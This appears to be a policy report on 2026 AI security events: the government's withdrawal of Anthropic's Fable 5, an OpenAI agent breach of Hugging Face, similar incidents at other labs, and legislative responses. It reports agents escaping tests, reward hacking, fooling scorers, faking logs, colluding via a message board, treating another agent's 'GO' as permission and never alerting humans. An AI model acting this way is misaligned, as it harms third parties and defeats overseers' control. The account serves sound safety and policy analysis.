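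*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers both hardening and access to models. The order gave agencies 30 days to make security tools easier to get for organizations such as rural hospitals and local utilities, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The head of the NSA would decide which models were covered, based on their hacking abilities. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing.

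The clearinghouse targeted the real bottleneck, but the order provided no new money for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked on taking office. Kingdon would have expected this, since officials who needed a policy quickly fell back on existing ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let a federal agency test their major models before release.

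### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. On May 22, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It says that in the month before launch it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards.

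Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose an export restriction on one company without writing a general rule. The license requirement applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

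A report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, had prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

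Anthropic thought the government had misjudged the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. The company later tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued that Fable 5 posed no unique danger.

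The administration's position is stronger if it was worried about what someone might find next. A minor way around the safeguards could be a sign of worse ones, and the government couldn't test for those quickly. But the official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That schedule was unrealistic given how slowly people were patching software.

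Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using them, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration was not seriously frightened by the model and was using the law against a company it disliked. The feud may well have made officials less patient, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 that month and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks.

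On June 26, the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safeguard that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the method Amazon reported, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also agreed to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters.

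### Why critics call it a licensing system

No law or order required AI developers to get permission before selling a product, as a licensing system would. But after June 12, developers knew that if they ignored a government request, the Commerce Department could demand a license the same day. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the "voluntary" program was therefore a preapproval system in practice, and cited the limits on GPT-5.6 as further proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise called the framework voluntary "in name only".

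The government's secrecy strengthened this view. The government did not publish the June 12 letter, which made its legal basis hard to examine. The Center for American Progress adds that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to release it. Under an ordinary licensing system, companies would at least know what standard they had to meet.

The administration describes its policy as a partnership. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down" regulation with a "hand-in-hand" approach to industry, and repeats that the order creates no licensing requirement. That is true of the order itself, since the letter to Anthropic rested on export law. But a company deciding whether to delay a launch will care more about what the government can do than about which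 law it uses, so the critics' label seems mostly fair.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". A company that says its product is too powerful to sell gets attention that advertising could not, and Anthropic confidentially filed to go public two months after the announcement. Partners would pay for the model after using up their free credits. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, had accused the company of fear-mongering to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favor it.

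The disclosures also hurt Anthropic's business, so if the warnings were only marketing, they backfired. The company gave up two months of general sales and then lost both new models for almost three weeks. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought this on itself. He wrote that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon will sooner or later find a government that believes it.

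A company can also profit from a true warning, but outsiders had few ways to check the companies' claims. Anthropic's claims helped bring about the executive order, and a report from another company led to the withdrawal. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this is the real form of capture, because unverified claims by private companies decided what the government did. The author wants a public body that could test such claims for every developer.

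### Control without a disaster

The Mythos case is evidence that governments can act on AI before people have been hurt. Only officials and software companies had to be convinced, and a technical demonstration was enough, much as the SolarWinds breach had persuaded officials without disrupting the public. The Commerce Department could also act quickly because it already had the legal power, as TSA did after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The episode showed that at least one agency can give an AI developer immediate orders, provided the courts would uphold them.

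But the order controlled who could use two finished models, and Anthropic could still train more powerful ones. The policy expert Dean Ball suggested that people worried about human extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Any slowdown would have come indirectly, from investors or developers who feared another ban.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, the day after the order. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, treats the release as a response. Training a frontier model takes far longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and marketing. The order also did little to keep the reported ability from foreigners, since CyberScoop found that older, open-source and Chinese models could already do what had alarmed the administration.

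## The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

A month after the order against Anthropic, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI had told them to attack programs set up for the test, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was an undirected AI breach. The breach did little damage, but it led Anthropic to search its own records. By the end of September the public knew that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real organizations too.

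### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on August 26, trace the first signs to May. OpenAI reported that on May 8 an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software to agents, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, some of them had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

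On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked the service out, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and testing resumed on July 7.

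According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI's main problem at this stage was failing to pass on what its staff had already detected.

The agents set up a new message board on July 8 and were soon online again. On July 10, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers. Early on July 12, most of the agents stopped, apparently because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

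Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an AI tool that screens the company's security alerts had spotted the intrusion. From the pattern of many thousands of automated actions, Hugging Face concluded that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know who was running the system or which model it used. The attack was therefore attributed to AI before anyone could name the attacker, the reverse of what happened in Minnesota. Commercial AI models refused to analyze the attack records because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from hackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

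OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents were gaining access to OpenAI's research network. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control, and a security alert that day prompted an investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

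OpenAI took a week after the breach ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also acted on OpenAI's network, because the alert that led to the discovery concerned activity there. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

### What the agents took

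The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, along with credentials and limited internal data. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents had also misused an account at another company, which OpenAI did not name, and a testing application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud provider.

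The cleanup probably cost more than the theft. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt a compromised research cluster. Criminals using Claude had taken far more data from their victims that year, and the attacks on Minnesota's water systems had disrupted more lives, but the breach of Hugging Face was alarming because OpenAI's agents carried it out.

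### OpenAI's explanation

Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI's announcement of the breach described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym. The models had supposedly gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers. The August reports give a fuller account of the causes.

One was cheating that training had rewarded. AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward when the result looks right. If it finds an unintended way to earn the reward, which researchers call reward hacking, training makes it more likely to do it again. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and got the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but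 the site had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine it was using and changed the time that way.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. This makes the explanation plausible, but OpenAI wrote only that the training "may have contributed". To show that it did, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved better.

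The agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret piece of text. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since an agent with a solvable task can finish it and stop. But agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI has since started training its models to tell someone when a task is impossible, as a human employee eventually would.

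Agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, and it thinks this led them to cooperate with agents they were not supposed to contact. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission, although the second had no more authority than it did. By contrast, Chinese hackers in 2025 had to pose as security testers to get Claude's help.

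The effort did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without doing the task. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym that describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They expected to fail that check and kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so they could have passed by submitting the text on the first night.

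### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They examined the message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning.

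Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were involved, but more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was growing took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public but ran in the test without its usual cyber safeguards.

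Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the breach during its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, which fits the common description of the breach as a theft of test answers. The researchers did not check the classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped. Still, the difference matters because looking up an answer is a shortcut, whereas fooling the scorer defeats the system that checks the agents' work.

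The agents also knew that they had gone beyond the task. One wrote that the user had authorized an attack only on the test target, not on Hugging Face. A few withdrew on ethical grounds, but most of those that raised concerns continued. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for consent. Another refused because it would be manipulating a real person. The first agent complied, while hundreds of others continued breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

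No agent alerted a human. The researchers found only three to six that considered it, and those reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. A clear reporting channel might have helped a little, but none of them looked for one. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group.

At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain entries the agents had faked. The faked entries that the researchers found were small, obvious trials. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer, and rarely about deceiving people. That is mildly reassuring about their motives, but a record faked well enough to fool a program could also mislead an investigator.

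Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the list of questions and could remove confidential information. There was far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their work did not cover how training produced the behavior or how OpenAI responded to the early signs, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

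### What OpenAI left out

AI executives called for more detail within days of the announcement, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this report omitted the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. It also lacked the computer code and agent messages that would have let outsiders follow the events more closely, although the accompanying blog post quotes some of the agents' messages and reasoning.

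The independent investigation found that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, so vague instructions are a poor explanation for the attack. OpenAI had the researchers remove some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. Those details would have helped outsiders judge whether other companies' models are likely to behave the same way.

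The most important omission may be the reasoning behind the June decision to let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that early signals could have led to an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Without knowing what the on-call staff thought was happening, nobody can tell whether they misjudged a clear danger or had become used to agents misbehaving, which would be a case of normalization of deviance.

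### A warning shot or a security lapse

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and evidence of what capable agents can do without human direction. Fortune (2026) had already used the phrase the day after the announcement, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) applied it to the risk facing hospitals, utilities and banks.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack*, by Ortutay, reports that some industry critics instead blamed security lapses at the AI companies. The evidence for lapses is strong. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the internal service. It kept the test running after the June alarm, and it did not use its monitors of agents' reasoning on the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is probably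 true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and an alert only helps if the people who receive it stop the test.

OpenAI's later experiments also support the critics' case. When OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and software from its public products, their tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100, so some of the danger came from the test conditions. But if a hundredfold reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would still have joined the attack. Seven might have been enough, because a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

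Poor security explains why the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why so many tried or why they continued after writing that they were out of bounds. Better security would have contained these agents without removing their inclination to break out, and it would have to keep working as the models improved. OpenAI's description of the breach as a warning shot seems right, though it was also a warning about OpenAI's own security.

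Others doubted OpenAI's motives. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the disclosure was a PR announcement first and an apology second. Altman was in Washington the following week to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios. A frightening story about the model's abilities might have helped to sell it. But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the breach once Hugging Face had evidence pointing to the company, and the August reports contain admissions that a marketing department would not have wanted.

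Hutchins also noted that hacking laws usually apply only when someone breaks in knowingly. OpenAI apparently did not intend the access, and the ruling against Robert Morris did not settle who is responsible in that situation.

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why it still made such an impression. The same unreleased model had already escaped from isolated test environments, as OpenAI had disclosed earlier that week. Anthropic had reported a similar escape by a Mythos model, which then emailed a researcher. Neither developer reported an outside victim in those cases. Hugging Face was a well-known company that had announced the attack before anyone knew who was responsible, so OpenAI's admission five days later also answered that question.

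Even people who agreed that the breach was a warning drew different lessons from it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought it proved that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, similarly saw it as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Delangue's lesson favors spreading capable models more widely, nearly the opposite of what advocates of limits on AI development would want people to learn.

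### The cases that came out afterward

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had broken into three real organizations across six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

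Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the connection open. The agents did not have to get around any limits on internet access. Their task was to break into a fictional company's systems, and they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

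This is fair for much of what happened, but the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four of these runs it recognized that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.
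- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The Opus runs are the hardest to explain as an honest mistake. In two of them, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, much as OpenAI's agents found reasons to continue.

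*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta disclosed a case on August 5, a day after it launched its first coding agent. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, Shepparton News reported. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed, so the Meta and Anthropic cases are not independent evidence of how often models hack other companies during testing.

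Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Six days later, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a public-facing Medicare statistics portal on June 18. Ortutay reports that the portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and that the agent did not reach any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the intrusion.

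| Whose agents | When it happened (2026) | When it became public | How they reached the internet | What they got into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | From April | July 30 | Connection left open by mistake | Three organizations |
| Google's | May | September 18 | Probably a connection left open by mistake | Three companies |
| OpenAI's | June 18 | September 24 | Unclear | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
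| OpenAI's | July 8 to 13 | July 16 and 21 | Got around the limits | Hugging Face |
| Meta's | Unclear | August 5 | Connection left open by mistake | One company |

At least three of the other cases began before the Hugging Face breach, but the public heard about that breach first because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it. Developers' records probably contain more such cases, and how many become known will depend on how thoroughly the developers search.

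The incidents had different causes, so they need different remedies. Checking the internet connection before a test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's, because the limits on OpenAI's agents were in place and the agents found ways around them. Containing agents like these takes several independent barriers and someone watching who has the authority to end the test.

Some tests connect agents to the internet on purpose. In one, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents used the developer platform GitHub in ways AISI had not intended. AISI stressed that the model had not escaped from anything, but wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Neither tighter isolation nor a check for accidental connections would have helped, because the agents misused access they had been given.

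Impossible tasks have also caused trouble outside OpenAI. An entry dated October 20 in the AI Incident Database describes agents that were given an impossible task by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated employees to ask for information about the test, but they obtained nothing confidential. In a later, unapproved test, agents got around a block and reached the site again.

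## How governments and companies responded to the Hugging Face breach

Two members of Congress introduced a bill within two days of OpenAI's announcement, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to the breach. By then, six AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House, the Federal Trade Commission had issued subpoenas, and lawmakers had written three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

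### The bills of July 23

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to report incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

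A shutdown order could follow a loss of control, an attempt by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, or conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

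The kill switch would probably not have stopped the breach. OpenAI could already end the test, but its on-call staff decided in June that this was unnecessary. The government could not have overruled them in time, because OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The bill's reporting rules might have helped more if OpenAI's staff had recognized the June alarm as an incident. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the bill would also require companies to preserve forensic records. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the service they had taken over.

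The bill leaves CISA to decide exactly which companies, models and incidents it covers. By then the agency had spent more than four years on an incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure without finishing it, so enforcement might have been slow even if the bill had passed quickly.

Some of these ideas predated the breach. In late June, Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, but it came from a 269-page draft they had published on June 4, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft.

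*Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the sponsors introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight as a separate bill seven weeks later. Representative Trahan's office dated its summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, so the breach can have had little influence on the July text. But it gave Trahan a new argument for the bill, and she told Nextgov that the breach was a preview of catastrophic risk. She was acting as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur.

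Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced another bill that day, which had even less to do with the breach. The bipartisan legislation would let AI companies share information about security threats, especially attempts by foreign rivals to copy American models by training on their outputs.

### Why the Senate had no path to a vote in September

Pressure on Congress had grown by mid-September, after AI companies issued dire warnings about their own technology. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory government standards, citing the summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

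Senate leaders had no bill they were ready to put to a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, preferred a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released it and he did not know whether it would win support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote and little time left before the elections.

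The committee that would handle the bill was also divided. Ted Cruz, its chairman, was working with Thune and wanted bipartisan agreement. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, opposed a light approach, and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so Republicans could not ignore such objections.

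President Trump opposed the whole effort. He called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Even if the Senate had agreed on a bill, Johnson would have had to schedule a House vote and Trump would have had to sign it.

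Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, took a narrower approach. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, he planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He thought broader AI legislation would be impossible before the midterms and probably until the new Congress in January. Under his bill, companies rather than the government would control the switch, so OpenAI would still have decided whether to continue its test in June.

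The disagreement over state laws also predated the breach. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all opposed parts of the draft that month. The breach made legislators more worried about AI agents, but it gave them no reason to agree on how much power states such as California should have.

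### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, about two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers of oversight: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

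Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this language to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it left open the option of making the measures law later.

One of OpenAI's failures was that its leaders did not hear what its staff had detected. An internal team that checks whether each problem has been fixed could have addressed this, but only if it had the authority to stop a test. The accord lets companies decide whether to give the team that authority.

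In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, using his preferred name for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

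At that meeting the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. It is building a system for AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

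The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
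| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord is still nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting the news site Semafor. A company could meet the December 31 deadline by signing an audit contract, because the audit has no deadline. TSA issued binding rules about three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, while the voluntary promises in the accord got dates 135 days after OpenAI's announcement. But the companies may take the promises more seriously than their legal status suggests, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

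### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control on January 3, 2027. They will take over the voting calendar from the people who had declined to schedule votes on AI bills. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, point out that Democrats will also gain subpoena power.

AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter asking the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for plans to regulate AI from the first day. Hickenlooper wanted outside evaluation of AI systems and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without effective human control. Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations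 and developer liability, citing recent cyber disruptions and AI hacking (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set up guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

A Democratic majority could bring an AI bill to a vote, but that wouldn't guarantee a law. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any AI law before 2029 needs his signature or many Republican votes.

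Other AI scandals will also take up Congress's time. In late November, the most recent entries in Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned investigations were mostly about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China in violation of export controls. Hearings on chip smuggling could make legislators more willing to regulate AI companies, but legislators would learn little from them about controlling agents.

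### Three proposals for binding rules

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act.

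*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Independent organizations |
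| What a developer needs before release | An evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | To meet safety standards set by the government | Government approval, as in a licensing system |
| Sponsors | Democratic | Both parties | Democratic |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place |

The breach is a useful test of these designs because the model that did most of the hacking was not on sale. A rule that requires evaluation only before release would not have covered OpenAI's test. The SAFE AI Act would also require evaluation before a company uses a model internally. Whether this would have applied in July depends on whether testing a model's capabilities counts as internal use. Government evaluators inside the company might at least have heard about the June alarm.

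The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help settle the question of unintended break-ins that *United States v. Morris* left open. If the act had been in force, Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI for the cost of rebuilding its systems, and other developers would have had a financial reason to contain their agents.

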